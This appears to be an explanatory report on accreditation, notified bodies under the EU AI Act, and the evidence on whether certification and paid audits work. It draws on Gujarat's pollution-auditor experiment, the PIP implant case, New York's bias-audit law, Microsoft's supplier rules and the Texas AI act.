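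Global ACI has replaced its predecessors' two recognition arrangements with one, which according to IAF (2026) covers the same scopes of accreditation as before. SAC, Singapore's accreditation body, reports that it became a full member and that its existing accreditations remain valid. UKAS told users to keep the IAF and ILAC marks during the transition and change to the new mark once it was available, so an IAF mark on a recent certificate is no reason to doubt it.

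Peer evaluation has more force under EU law than elsewhere, because national authorities must accept accreditations from any member state's accreditation body that has passed it. The European co-operation for Accreditation cites a 2022 report in which the Commission found the legal framework solid and effective. The Commission now plans to revise that framework along with the rules on standards and market surveillance, according to CEN-CENELEC's *European Product Act*, so some details may change.

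Peer evaluation has a particular weakness when applied to AI. It works well when the evaluators know the field at least as well as the body they are evaluating, but accreditation bodies everywhere started on ISO/IEC 42001 at about the same time. Evaluators can tell whether another body followed ISO/IEC 17011, but they may be no better than that body at judging whether an auditor asked the right questions about a language model.

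BSI went to three accreditation bodies for the same standard, although UKAS sums up the principle as "accredited once, accepted everywhere". Part of the reason is legal, because UKAS has not been an EU member state's accreditation body since Brexit. The American accreditation presumably helps with customers who know ANAB's name. A small certifier that can afford only one accreditation may find that some buyers ask for another.

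### Who accredits for ISO/IEC 42001

The Dutch accreditation body RvA was among the first to accredit certifiers for ISO/IEC 42001. BSI (2024) announced its RvA accreditation on 9 December 2024, about seven months before ISO/IEC 42006 was published. UKAS followed in November 2025, also accrediting BSI first (BSI, 2025). UKAS had been assessing seven certifiers in a first group and had 12 more in a second. LRQA and ISOQAR, both in the first group, have since received their accreditations, ISOQAR's according to EW News.

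In the United States, ANAB accredited the German certifier DQS in February 2026, according to DQS (2026), and BSI in March, according to BSI (2026). ANAB had accredited others earlier. *ISO 42001 accreditation bodies*, a page from the compliance-software company Sprinto, calls ANAB the largest accreditor for the standard and names Schellman as the first certifier it accredited. Japan's ISMS-AC has accredited the two certifiers mentioned earlier, and India's NABCB accepts applications.

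All these accreditations are for certifying management systems. PECB (2026) announced that UKAS has accredited it to certify *people* who implement or audit AI management systems, with effect from 18 August 2026. A PECB certificate can help the CV firm choose whom to hire, but it isn't evidence about the CV tool. The management-system certifiers couldn't use their ISO/IEC 42001 accreditation to back a certificate for the tool either. For that, the employer should look for accreditation for product certification or testing, with the relevant AI scheme or test named in the scope.

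### How to check, and what an unaccredited certificate lacks

If the CV firm's certificate shows the UKAS mark, the employer can look up the certifier's schedule of accreditation, which lists what UKAS has approved. UKAS's *Schedule of Accreditation* (2026) for BSI runs to 34 pages and had reached issue 191 by April 2026. It lists offices separately, with eight ticks for Dubai and one for Reston, Virginia. The employer should therefore check that the current issue covers ISO/IEC 42001 and the office that did the work.

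The date of accreditation also matters. If UKAS accredited a certifier for the standard in March 2026, a certificate from June 2025 was unaccredited when issued, even if the certifier was already accredited for ISO 9001. The employer can ask whether the certifier has since reviewed the file and reissued the certificate.

A company can call itself an accreditation body without having passed a peer evaluation, so the employer should also check that an unfamiliar one has signed the international arrangement for management-system certification. Being a signatory for laboratories alone isn't enough.

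An unaccredited certificate may come from an equally good audit, but the employer has no outside evidence of this. Perhaps nobody has watched the auditors at work or checked that the certifier doesn't sell advice to its clients. If the certifier ignores a complaint, there is no accreditation body to take it to. Foreign buyers have no recognition arrangement to rely on. These gaps may not matter much for a small purchase, but an employer that writes ISO/IEC 42001 into a contract should specify accredited certification.

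### What the AI Act requires of notified bodies

Designation gives a body a public task, and member states have to satisfy themselves that the body can do it. They can use accreditation, which is an opinion about competence, as evidence, and Jacobs and colleagues describe this as the preferred method. But the accreditation has to be of the right kind. The preferred standard for Annex VII work is ISO/IEC 17065, so an accreditation to certify ISO/IEC 42001, which comes under ISO/IEC 17021-1, isn't a good substitute.

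Under Article 28 of the AI Act, each member state names at least one *notifying authority* to assess, designate and monitor conformity assessment bodies. The state can leave the assessment and monitoring to its national accreditation body. According to the Future of Life Institute's reprint of the Act, the authority needs enough competent staff, with expertise in areas such as information technology, AI and law, including the supervision of fundamental rights.

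Under Article 29, the body's application describes the assessments it wants to do and the types of AI it wants to cover, and includes its accreditation certificate if it has one. Under Article 30, the authority then notifies the Commission and the other member states, which can object within two weeks if the notification includes an accreditation certificate, or within two months if it relies on other evidence. The body can start work only if nobody objects in time.

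Article 31 (reproduced in Future of Life Institute's *Article 31*) requires a notified body to be independent of the provider, the provider's competitors and anyone else with an economic interest in the system. The body may not offer consultancy that might conflict with its independence. For example, it couldn't advise the stadium's face recognition supplier on improving its training data and then assess the result. The ban explicitly covers the body, its top management and its assessors, but not sister companies in the same group, so a careful authority would also ask what those companies sell.

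The body must keep what it learns confidential and carry liability insurance. It also needs permanent access to enough staff with experience of the relevant types of AI, data and legal requirements. It may use outside experts, but must know enough to evaluate their work, which could be difficult if it plans to subcontract work because it lacks the expertise. Accredia's *Notified bodies* reports that European accreditation bodies have added a chapter on subcontracting to their common rules for accrediting would-be notified bodies.

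### The codes for types of AI

The European Union's Omnibus, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), added Annex XIV, a list of codes that define the scope of a designation.

| Codes | What they cover |
|---|---|
| AIP 0102 to 0112 | AI under one of 11 product laws, such as those on toys (0102) and medical devices (0111) |
| AIB 0201 to 0203 | Remote biometric identification, biometric categorisation and emotion recognition |
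| AIH 0101 | Expert systems and other symbolic AI, search and optimisation |
| AIH 0201 to 0205 | Machine learning on structured data, signals and audio, text, or images and video, and systems that learn from their environment |
| AIH 0301 | Generative AI, including systems built on general-purpose models |
| AIH 0401 | Other emerging AI, including agents |

A body that wanted to assess the stadium's system would presumably apply for AIB 0201, which covers the use, and AIH 0204, which covers the technology. There is no AIP 0101, because the Omnibus moved machinery out of this part of the Act. There is no code for employment either, so no body can get a designation to assess the CV tool.

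The technology codes are broad. AIH 0301 covers both a program that drafts radiology reports and one that generates pictures for a toy, though assessing them takes very different skills. The product codes narrow this down, but an authority that checks only whether a body's staff understand generative AI could approve a body that lacks the other skills it needs. The Commission can add or change codes without a new law.

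### One medical-device body, from application to designation

The makers of the lung cancer software from the earlier example might go to BSI's Dutch notified body, which is number 2797 on the *Member list on August 4th, 2026* (2026) from Team-NB, the association of medical-device notified bodies. BSI would need a designation under the AI Act as well as the one it has under medical-device law.

In the meantime, a body notified under a product law may be able to assess high-risk AI against Articles 8 to 15 under a transitional power in the amended Article 43(3). It can do so if the authority responsible for its existing notification has already assessed its independence, its freedom from consultancy and its competence, as Article 31 requires. The competence test includes having permanent staff who know the relevant types of AI. A body already approved for diagnostic software has a better case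 than one whose last assessment concentrated on hip implants, which would struggle to show that it has such staff.

BSI must apply for designation by 28 January 2028. For software that reads CT scans, the natural codes are AIP 0111 and AIH 0204. If the software also used a language model to draft the radiologist's report, BSI would probably need AIH 0301 as well.

The Omnibus offers bodies like BSI a single application and a unified assessment under both laws. The authority that already designates them runs the assessment unless the member state chooses another. This option applies only where the product law provides for such a procedure. If medical-device law doesn't, BSI can still submit documents from its existing designation to speed up the process. A body notified under several product laws needs to apply only once, and its designation then counts for all of them.

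Once the Dutch authority is satisfied, it notifies the Commission and the other member states and waits for objections. BSI would keep the number 2797 because, according to the European Commission's *Article 35*, each notified body has one number, no matter how many laws it works under.

Bodies must apply for designation by 28 January 2028, but they don't have to be designated by then. The high-risk rules for AI in medical devices start on 2 August 2028. Recital 18 of the Omnibus describes the transitional power as lasting 18 months from 27 July 2026, so it would end six months before anyone has to use it. Article 43(3) gives no end date, so a body could argue that the power continues while its application is pending. If the recital is right, a body that applies on the last day can't assess anything new under the Act until it is designated. If that body has no accreditation certificate, its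 authority would have about four months to assess it, finishing around the start of June to leave two months for objections before the rules start.

According to the same recital, bodies can also apply after the 18 months, but a late applicant's customers may have to wait. The software company should now ask BSI when it intends to apply and for which codes.

### How many bodies there are, and who works for them

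In November 2025 the AI Act had no notified bodies, according to Hovestadt, a conference speaker quoted by RAPS (2025), a professional society for regulatory affairs. That statement is a year old and predates the Omnibus. The Commission must publish and update a list of designated bodies, so a provider can check it for a body with the right codes.

Governments' late start has slowed the process, because bodies can't apply for designation until there is an authority to apply to. Member states had until 2 August 2025 to name their authorities, and *Who Oversees AI in the EU?* reports that most were behind schedule a week before the deadline. Medtech Insight's *Notified Bodies Warn Of Hurdles In The Way Of Their AI Designations* also reports that some states were late in appointing the authorities that designate.

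Medical devices offer a discouraging precedent. The EU adopted its current regulation in 2017, but only 18 bodies held a designation under it in 2020. The number rose to 25 in 2021, 36 in 2022 and 42 in 2023, according to Team-NB's *Medical Device Survey 2025* (2026). The low number at the start created certification bottlenecks, according to a document published by the Council of the European Union.

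Counting the bodies also overstates their capacity. At the end of 2025, 41 bodies had issued 17,260 certificates under the medical-device regulations, but 33 of them had issued fewer than 300 each and the median was 68, so the other eight must have issued well over half the total. If two or three of the largest bodies were designated late for AI, most of the others would be too small to take on their customers quickly.

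In its position paper *European Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), Team-NB warned that a separate designation for AI might take too long to produce enough bodies. It preferred to build on the software codes that medical-device bodies already have. By October 2025 it said the shortage of bodies could "massively hinder" the AI Act, according to Taylor (2025) in *Euro Roundup*. Its members have an interest in an easier procedure, but the figures from their own field support them. The Omnibus has since met part of the request and postponed the obligations for medical devices by a year.

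More time won't by itself produce specialists. At a 2025 conference, people from the medical technology sector said it was hard to hire software and AI experts who could help them with the Act, according to RAPS's *Euro Convergence*. Notified bodies compete for these experts with manufacturers and with AI companies, which can usually pay more. A year later, when notified bodies faced backlogs and pressure to cut costs, speakers at the same conference discussed using AI in the assessments (RAPS). An AI tool could save an assessor days of checking whether a technical file is complete, but that would not justify employing fewer people who can judge whether the test in the file was any good.

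### Private bodies, named bodies, public authorities or self-declaration

The owner of a new scheme for AI systems has to decide who will do the assessing. The table compares four choices.

| | Accredited private bodies | Bodies named by a regulator | A public authority | Self-declaration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expertise | They can specialise and work across countries; accreditation checks their competence | The regulator can demand particular skills, such as knowledge of hiring discrimination | It learns from every provider's cases but is limited by public pay | The developer knows the system best |
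| Independence | They are separate from the developer but live on its fees | Much the same, though the regulator can remove a lax body | It doesn't compete for customers but may face political pressure | None |
| Cost | Developers pay, and competition keeps prices down | Developers pay, and the state also pays for selection and monitoring | Taxpayers pay, or developers through fees | Lowest |
| Access to confidential models | By contract, so the developer can refuse | The law can require access, with a duty of secrecy | Strongest, if the law grants powers to demand it | Complete, but no outsider sees anything |

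Accredited private bodies are a good option for assessing tools like CV screening, because there are many such tools and a laboratory can run the name test without seeing the model's parameters. The number of certifiers can also grow fairly quickly, judging by the 19 in UKAS's two groups. The weak point is the contract between the assessing body and the developer. Jacobs and colleagues note that scholars have criticised the same arrangement in the AI Act. A developer that dislikes one laboratory's standards can hire another. Accreditation limits how far a laboratory can go to keep a customer, but an accreditation assessor who visits every year or two won't see most of the laboratory's decisions.

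A regulator that designates the bodies itself can address some of these problems. It could require every body to employ someone who understands discrimination in hiring, which a general accreditation might not require, and remove bodies whose results are consistently too favourable. But designation leaves fewer bodies and longer waits, as medical-device makers found. It makes most sense where a wrong decision does serious harm and the number of systems is manageable.

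A public authority is most attractive for assessing the most advanced models. Their developers guard the parameters closely and may not want to show them to a company that also works for a competitor. An authority can demand access by law and doesn't depend on the developer for future work. The AI Act allows for this arrangement, since Article 31 waives the insurance requirement where a member state is itself directly responsible for an assessment. Staffing is the obvious constraint. The EU unit that evaluates advanced models had 36 people in July 2026, days before the Commission gained the power to demand access to such models, according to Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*. A unit of that size could examine a few models thoroughly but could not assess every CV tool in Europe.

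Self-declaration suits low-risk products and also systems that change too often for an outside body to keep up with. The developer can test every release on the day it is ready, which no outside body could do at the same price. The declaration is worth more if the developer has to publish its test method and results, because a customer or a rival can then repeat the test.

A scheme owner can use different assessors for different tasks. The CV firm could run the short release tests itself and leave the yearly full test to an accredited laboratory. If the scheme owner chose the laboratory and collected the fee, the firm couldn't look for a more lenient one. The owner would need enough laboratories to choose from, but for a new AI test there may be only one or two at first.

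## Evidence on whether certification and paid audits work

A certificate is worth paying for only if certification makes organisations behave better, or at least identifies those that already do. Its value also depends on auditors reporting what they find, even though the companies they audit usually choose and pay them. Researchers have studied both questions in older fields, mainly pollution control. The evidence on management-system certificates is moderately encouraging. The evidence on auditors who depend on their clients for work is bad, though one fairly simple reform made such auditors much more honest.

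### Certified and uncertified companies

Companies choose whether to seek certification, so comparing certified companies with uncertified ones can mislead. If certified makers of CV-screening tools received half as many complaints as uncertified ones, certification might have improved them, or careful companies might have been more likely to apply. An employer choosing a tool may not need to know which explanation is right, because certified companies would have fewer complaints either way. A government considering compulsory certification does need to know, because forcing careless companies to get certified helps only if certification changes how they behave.

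*Quality Management and Job Quality* (Levine and Toffel, 2010) studied nearly 1,000 Californian companies, matching those that adopted ISO 9001 with similar ones that didn't. The adopters were far less likely to go out of business. Those that survived grew faster, and their injury rates fell slightly, but the total cost of their injuries did not. Matching accounts only for differences that researchers can see. It would miss, for example, that an owner who expects to close next year won't pay for a certificate. Survival also shows little about whether the products got better.

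Potoski and Prakash (2005), in *Green Clubs and Voluntary Governance*, studied ISO 14001, the environmental management standard, at 3,709 large American industrial facilities, 151 of which were certified by the end of 2001. They measured the share of months in 2000 and 2001 in which regulators listed each facility as breaking clean-air rules. Certified facilities averaged 11.4% and the others 12.5%. After adjusting for the facilities' characteristics and for selection, they estimated that certification reduced this share by 7.7 percentage points, which they put at roughly 25 days a year.

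Adjusting for selection made the gap larger, although most people would expect it to shrink the gap because they assume that well-run facilities seek certificates. Facilities that had always obeyed the rules, or never had, were the least likely to join. Those with middling records and frequent inspections were more likely to. The model's estimates imply that, without the certificate, these facilities would have done worse than others.

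That inference is fragile. The paper's standard error implies a 95% range of about 1 to 14 points. The estimate also depends on the assumption that a facility's emissions affect its compliance only by influencing whether it seeks a certificate, yet a facility that emits more may well have more equipment that can break. Several other models in the paper did give similar results. The unadjusted averages are also inconsistent, because the whole sample cannot average 11.4%, as the paper reports, if the uncertified 96% averaged 12.5%.

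*Covenants with weak swords*, by the same two researchers, finds that certified facilities also reduced their emissions more than uncertified ones. It covers over 3,000 facilities regulated under the same American law, so it adds a second outcome but isn't really independent confirmation.

Other voluntary programmes did worse. Potoski and Prakash cite King and Lenox's finding that Responsible Care, the American chemical industry's programme, did not appear to reduce its members' emissions, even though it too required environmental management systems. They also cite a study which found that electric utilities that had promised the government they would cut carbon dioxide emissions cut them no more than other utilities did. Research on environmental management systems in general is similarly divided, according to *Which types of environmental management systems are related to greater environmental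 improvements*.

Potoski and Prakash suspect that ISO 14001 had a better result than Responsible Care because outside audits make it harder to adopt a standard only on paper, though they acknowledge that this is conjecture. King and Lenox's description of Responsible Care as self-regulation without sanctions is consistent with that explanation. Potoski and Prakash do not claim that ISO 14001 would work where regulation is weaker. Every facility in their sample already had to obey clean-air laws, and the average one was inspected about once a year. A firm with an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate in a country without an AI law does not face similar legal pressure.

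None of these studies covers ISO/IEC 27001, the information-security standard, or ISO/IEC 42001, so applying their results to either is partly guesswork. Counting security breaches would be a poor way to judge ISO/IEC 27001, because a well-run company detects more of its breaches. ISO/IEC 42001 is less than three years old, so no certificate has run its normal three-year term. A good study would run a test like the name test on tools from certified and uncertified firms, before and after certification. A government could get a firmer answer by offering to pay for certification and choosing the recipients by lottery.

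### Gujarat's pollution auditors

The best evidence on auditors comes from a randomised experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat. Since 1996 the state has required heavily polluting plants to hire auditors, who visit three times a year, measure air and water pollution, and report to the state's pollution control board. Audit teams needed scientific qualifications and had to renew their approval every two years. No firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and an auditor who filed false reports could lose the right to work as an auditor.

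The plants chose and paid their auditors. They paid about 24,000 rupees on average for an audit, while a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind of plant, cost around 40,000. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) concludes that auditors often skipped some of the measurements.

The researchers and the board took 473 plants and randomly chose about half of them for a new system, which ran through 2009 and 2010:

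- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, whatever the audit found.
- Engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the readings without warning, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, the more accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Near the end, the colleges also repeated readings at a sample of plants under the old system. Auditors had reported 93% of these plants as within the legal limit for particulates (soot and dust) from boilers, but the colleges found 59% above it. Nearly three quarters of the auditors' readings lay just under the limit, compared with 19% of the colleges' readings. Across all pollutants, auditors falsely reported about 29% of readings as compliant.

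The new system cut these false reports by about 80% but didn't end them. Under it, 39% of auditors' particulate readings were still just below the limit, compared with 14% of the colleges' readings. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, and they reported more violations at plants in the new one, so the improvement can't be due simply to more honest firms signing up.

About six months after the last audits, pollution at plants in the new system was 0.21 standard deviations lower on average than at the others. Almost all of the reduction was in water pollution. The share of readings within the legal limit hardly changed, because the improvement came from the dirtiest plants. This is consistent with how the board punished violations, since plants slightly over the limit risked little even if auditors reported honestly. The board threatened closure or cut off utilities in more than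 70% of cases where pollution exceeded ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10% of cases where it was less than one and a half times the limit.

The pollution result is less certain than the reporting result. Part of it comes from a few very dirty plants under the old system, and capping the top 1% of readings roughly halves the effect. The researchers give good reasons for believing those readings, such as the plants' long records of violations. They couldn't test the reform's four parts separately, but reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests the bonus mattered. The experiment lasted only two years, and the colleges might have started colluding with the auditors if it had run longer.

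Duflo and colleagues tentatively estimate that the reform cost $1,300 per plant and brought benefits of $7,300. Gujarat has since adopted much of it across the state. 3ie (2019), a funder of the research, reports that the board approved random assignment, a fixed fee and rechecks in 2012 and began to introduce them in 2015. J-PAL, a research network to which the economists belong, reports in its case study *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution* that software now assigns the auditors, so neither auditors nor officials can influence who audits whom.

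### What an AI scheme could copy

The owner of a scheme for CV tools could copy all four parts. It would charge every firm a flat fee, keep a list of accredited laboratories, and pick one at random for each yearly test. A second laboratory would repeat one test in five, using the same version of the tool and a fresh sample.

Suppose the first laboratory reports two changed outcomes in 628 CVs when it swaps in Polish names, and the second finds 13, or about 2%. If 2% is the true rate, an honest laboratory would find two or fewer only about three times in 10,000. A gap that wide justifies an investigation after a single recheck, while smaller gaps suggest a problem only if the same laboratory repeatedly errs in its clients' favour. Rechecks are in one way easier for software than for factories, because a plant's emissions vary from day to day but a software firm can keep the tested version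 unchanged, provided the language model's supplier doesn't alter the model in the meantime.

Auditors' bonuses need careful design, because paying for each violation found would encourage auditors to report violations that don't exist. Gujarat instead rewarded auditors for matching the results of the rechecks.

Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the experiment's first year, far more than a new AI test is likely to have. If there are only one or two laboratories, the owner could ask a university to do the rechecks.

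Management-system audits are harder to recheck because they produce judgements rather than measurements. A second team could examine the same releases and impact assessments without seeing the first team's findings, but two competent auditors may honestly disagree about whether an assessment is adequate. The flat fee is easier to copy because certifiers already calculate audit time from a common table. The main obstacle is that ISO/IEC 42001 certification is voluntary, so a firm that does not want an assigned auditor can use a certifier outside the scheme unless the law or its customers require that scheme.

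### The PIP breast implants

An honest auditor can miss a dangerous fault by checking the wrong things. The French company Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) made breast implants from cheap industrial silicone, and about 300,000 women received them (DW, *ECJ rules against woman given faulty breast implants*, 2017). To sell the implants in the EU, PIP needed a notified body, and it appointed the German certifier TÜV Rheinland to audit its quality system (Brick Court Chambers, *Comfort for notified body in breast implant case*, 2017).

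TÜV certified that the implants met the safety rules. It has maintained that it was only responsible for inspecting the manufacturing process, not the implants themselves, according to Medical Xpress' *Court clears German safety body in breast implant scare* (2015). The French authorities established in 2010 what the implants contained.

Elisabeth Schmitt, who had received PIP implants in Germany and had them removed, sued TÜV for €40,000 because PIP was insolvent by then. She argued that PIP's delivery notes and invoices would have shown it wasn't using approved silicone. The European Court of Justice (2017) ruled that, under the medical-device law of the time, a notified body had no general duty to make unannounced inspections, examine devices or go through the manufacturer's business records. But a body with evidence that a device might not comply had to take all the steps necessary to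 do its job.

*Elisabeth Schmitt v TÜV Rheinland LGA Products GmbH* (Palmer and Campbell, 2017) explains that, in the PIP breast implant case, the EU court confirmed that notified bodies exist to protect the people who use the devices, and left national courts to decide whether those people can claim damages from notified bodies. DW therefore goes too far in reporting that the court found TÜV not responsible for the health risks. National courts disagreed about what certifiers had to do, according to *PIP Breast Implants, the EU's New Approach for Goods* (2017). In France, one court held TÜV liable in 2013 and an appeal court cleared it in 2015, but the litigation continued. The EU's current medical-device regulation requires unannounced audits.

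PIP is a single case, famous because the system failed, so it can't show how often notified bodies miss such faults. PIP also deceived people deliberately, which most companies don't do. But the case shows what auditors of a quality system can miss if nobody compares the paperwork with the product. The CV firm could name one language model in its technical file and quietly run a cheaper one for customers. An auditor who read only the file and the release procedure would find nothing wrong, but one who checked the model supplier's invoices would spot the switch in a few minutes.

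### New York's bias audits

New York City's Local Law 144 comes closest to a real-world trial of compulsory AI audits. Since July 2023, employers in the city may use an automated tool for hiring or promotion decisions only if an independent auditor has checked it for bias within the past year. They must also publish information about the audit and notify candidates.

*Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (2024) describes the main measure, the *impact ratio*. The auditor divides each group's selection rate by the highest rate of any group. If a tool shortlists 20% of men and 16% of women, the ratio for women is 0.8. The law sets no minimum, so a tool can't fail the audit, although a low ratio might help an applicant who sues under discrimination law.

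*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) notes that the city's rules also leave much to the auditor, including how to get access to the tool, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it. Auditors generally use historical data, which in some circumstances can come from other employers, so an employer could publish a good ratio based on other employers' vacancies. Galdon Clavell and González Sendino (2025), in *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems*, list impact ratios, the reliability of data and the coverage of demographic groups among the problems they met while building software for these audits. Small groups make the ratio unstable. If 50 women applied, the tool shortlisted eight of them and the ratio was 0.8, shortlisting one more or one fewer would change it to 0.9 or 0.7.

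Few employers published audits at first. *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* cites a count of 19 audits in the law's first six months. In *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright, Muenster and colleagues had students check 391 employers and found audit reports from 18. They didn't conclude that the other 373 were breaking the law, because employers decide for themselves whether the law covers their tools. An outsider can't tell whether an employer without a published audit is ignoring the law, doesn't use such a tool, or has decided that its tool doesn't count.

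A later audit by the New York State Comptroller examined how the city enforced the law. The city's consumer and worker protection department had reviewed 32 companies and found one problem, while the Comptroller's staff found 17 potential violations, according to RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026). Although these violations were unproven, a difference that large suggests that the department's reviews were missing a lot. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the Comptroller called enforcement "ineffective" and criticised both the handling of complaints and the accuracy of the reviews.

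According to the Comptroller's announcement, reposted by the blog 100 Percent Bronx (2025), the department had particular trouble when employers neither disclosed their use of AI nor posted an audit. These were the employers it most needed to find, but applicants could offer little help because they often didn't know that a tool had screened them.

Poor enforcement of Local Law 144 doesn't prove that bias audits are useless. Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that the department has promised to adopt most of the Comptroller's recommendations. But even honest auditors can't help if employers can avoid an audit by staying silent. The EU's database of high-risk systems should reduce this problem, though it won't include providers who wrongly believe that their tools fall outside Annex III altogether.

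### From factories to AI

The Gujarat results on factories should apply fairly well to AI audits that follow a fixed procedure, such as the name test, but less well to an auditor's opinion of a risk assessment. A pollutant has a unit of measurement and a legal limit, and two technicians can measure it with the same equipment, while fairness has no unit, limit or common method of measurement until a scheme defines them.

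The auditors also differ, since Gujarat's were local firms competing on price, while many AI certifiers are international companies with valuable reputations and oversight from accreditation bodies. Duflo and colleagues caution that their findings may not apply to other sectors, and accept that reputation can be a stronger incentive in markets with a few large auditors. They add that recent American experience shows that reporting doesn't stay reliable without oversight, even in very concentrated markets. TÜV Rheinland was also a well-known firm.

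A client can replace a strict auditor with a lenient one in any field, so the conflict of interest doesn't depend on what the auditor measures. Auditors probably fabricate results less often in AI certification than they did in Gujarat. They also have less need to, because they can please a client by choosing an undemanding metric or accepting a weak justification, without writing anything false. Rechecks would not catch this unless the scheme fixed the method in advance.

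The table compares the conditions in which auditors worked in each case with those for an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate.

| | Gujarat's new system | PIP | New York's law | ISO/IEC 42001 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the auditor? | Nobody, the choice is random | The manufacturer | The employer or the tool's vendor | The client |
| What does the auditor examine? | Pollution, against legal limits | The quality system | Selection rates, with no pass mark | The management system |
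| Does anyone repeat the work? | Yes, for 20% of readings | No routine tests of the implants | Not routinely | Accreditation assessors read some files and watch some audits |
| What follows a bad result? | Penalties, severe only for the worst polluters | Refusal or loss of the certificate | Nothing under this law | Correction, or refusal or loss of the certificate |

Gujarat's reform had two advantages that the table leaves out. The board already had a good idea of which plants needed an audit, and it had a record of punishing violations. In the year before the experiment, it had cut off the utilities of about a tenth of the plants. Honest reports would probably have changed much less if nobody had acted on them.

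A scheme owner who can't afford the whole package of reforms might start with rechecks. Duflo and colleagues expect these to do little to make auditors more honest as long as clients choose their auditors, because auditors can still win work by being known as lenient. But even a few dozen rechecks would show the owner how often the first results are wrong, and so whether the rest is worth paying for.

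## How certificates and outside audits are used where the law does not require them

No law requires the CV firm to get an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate. It may still want one because a large customer asks for it, or because following a recognised framework could help it in court. Some developers of the most capable AI models now let outsiders review their claims about risk, on terms that the developers largely set.

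### A large buyer's requirements

Microsoft's supplier rules show how a purchaser can give suppliers a commercial reason to adopt a voluntary standard. Under Microsoft's *Supplier Security & Privacy Assurance (SSPA) Program Guide* (2026), enrolled suppliers declare every year that they meet the company's data protection requirements. Suppliers of AI systems must support their declaration on Section K, which covers AI, with outside evidence, either an assessor's letter or an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate. Microsoft's purchasing tools check each supplier's status before a deal can go ahead. If a supplier takes more than 90 days to complete its declaration, its status changes from green to red and it receives no new orders for the work in question until it completes the declaration.

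Under version 11 of the guide, Microsoft accepted only the certificate if the supplier's AI had a "sensitive use", such as university admissions, credit scoring, medical diagnosis or risk scores in criminal justice. Recruitment wasn't on the list, but the list was open-ended and covered effects on "life opportunities", so the CV tool would probably have counted. Version 12, from March 2026, drops this rule but extends the AI requirements to companies that deploy or run AI systems for Microsoft. Previously, the requirements applied only to companies that publish AI systems. The guide gives no reason for dropping the rule. Perhaps too few suppliers had a certificate. Individual Microsoft departments can still add their own requirements.

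If Microsoft bought the CV tool as a hosted subscription, the firm would handle applicants' CVs, which Microsoft counts as personal data. The firm would then need outside evidence on data protection and security, probably including an ISO/IEC 27001 certificate for the service, as well as the evidence on Section K. Unless it also had a privacy certificate (ISO/IEC 27701), an assessor would have to examine its data protection anyway. Adding Section K to that assessment would probably cost less than an ISO/IEC 42001 certification audit, which takes nine or ten auditor days and is followed by surveillance every year. The ISO/IEC 42001 certificate is therefore probably not worth buying for this one customer, and it makes sense mainly if several customers will accept it.

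The assessor's letter is also stricter than an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate in one respect. Microsoft accepts only a letter without reservations, so the supplier must fix every fault before sending it, whereas a certifier can issue a certificate while minor nonconformities are still open. However, the person who writes the letter may have weaker credentials than a certification team. The assessor can be an ISO auditor qualified for the relevant standard, or someone certified by a professional privacy or security association, provided they have enough technical training and subject knowledge.

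Microsoft wants an ISO/IEC 27001 security certificate that covers the software service it is buying, and asks suppliers not to send one for a data centre. For AI, Microsoft's table of requirements instructs suppliers only to "Submit ISO 42001". A supplier could therefore submit a certificate that doesn't cover the product, and a reviewer would have to notice the mismatch. A buyer that copies these rules should specify the scope it expects.

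### What a firm can gain in an American court

Texas lawmakers reward companies for finding their own violations. The *Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act* bans certain practices, including developing or deploying AI with the intent to discriminate unlawfully. It took effect on 1 January 2026, according to a law firm's note, *A Red State Model for Comprehensive AI Laws*. The attorney general enforces the act, and individuals can't sue under it.

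Before suing, the attorney general must give the company written notice and 60 days to fix the violation. The case ends if the company fixes it, documents how it did so and changes its policies to prevent another. Otherwise the penalty is $10,000 to $12,000 for each violation a court considers curable and $80,000 to $200,000 for each one it considers incurable. A continuing violation can cost up to $40,000 a day.

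The company escapes liability if it discovered the violation in one of four ways:

- through feedback from a developer, a deployer or someone else who believed there was a violation
- through testing, including deliberate attempts to make the system fail
- by following guidelines from state agencies
- through an internal review, if the company "substantially complies" with a recognised framework

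The act names one framework, the most recent version of the generative AI profile that the US standards agency NIST publishes with its AI Risk Management Framework. It also accepts other nationally or internationally recognised frameworks for managing AI risk. A court might well accept ISO/IEC 42001, which the act does not name, but the attorney general could argue that it is a management-system standard and only partly about risk.

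To use the internal-review defence, the CV firm would have to show that it substantially complied with the framework and that its own review found the violation. It doesn't need a certificate for either. A certificate would be decent evidence of compliance within its scope, but not of who found the violation or how. For that, the firm could use a dated internal audit report, which it should have if it follows ISO/IEC 42001.

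Certification adds nothing to the other three routes. If the firm discovered the violation by running the name test, it would have a defence even if it had never used NIST's framework. The act also presumes that a company used reasonable care, whether or not it followed a framework, though the attorney general can rebut this presumption. So Texas protects a firm that tests its product at least as much as one that only manages it well, which seems right.

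The defence is less valuable than it looks because the act demands so little. A CV tool that marks down Polish names by accident probably doesn't violate the act, since a worse result for one group isn't enough to prove intent. The defence may matter more once the firm knows about the problem. An internal report of discrimination could later help the attorney general argue that the firm meant it to continue, and a firm that feared this might prefer not to check for discrimination. The Texas Legislature did not make the defence conditional on fixing what the review found. The defence applies only to the attorney general's action under the act, so it wouldn't defeat a claim under other discrimination law.

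A well-kept management system also helps a firm respond to complaints. After someone complains through the official website, the attorney general can demand a description of an AI system's purpose, data, outputs, performance metrics, known limitations and monitoring. A firm that follows ISO/IEC 42001 should have most of this on file.

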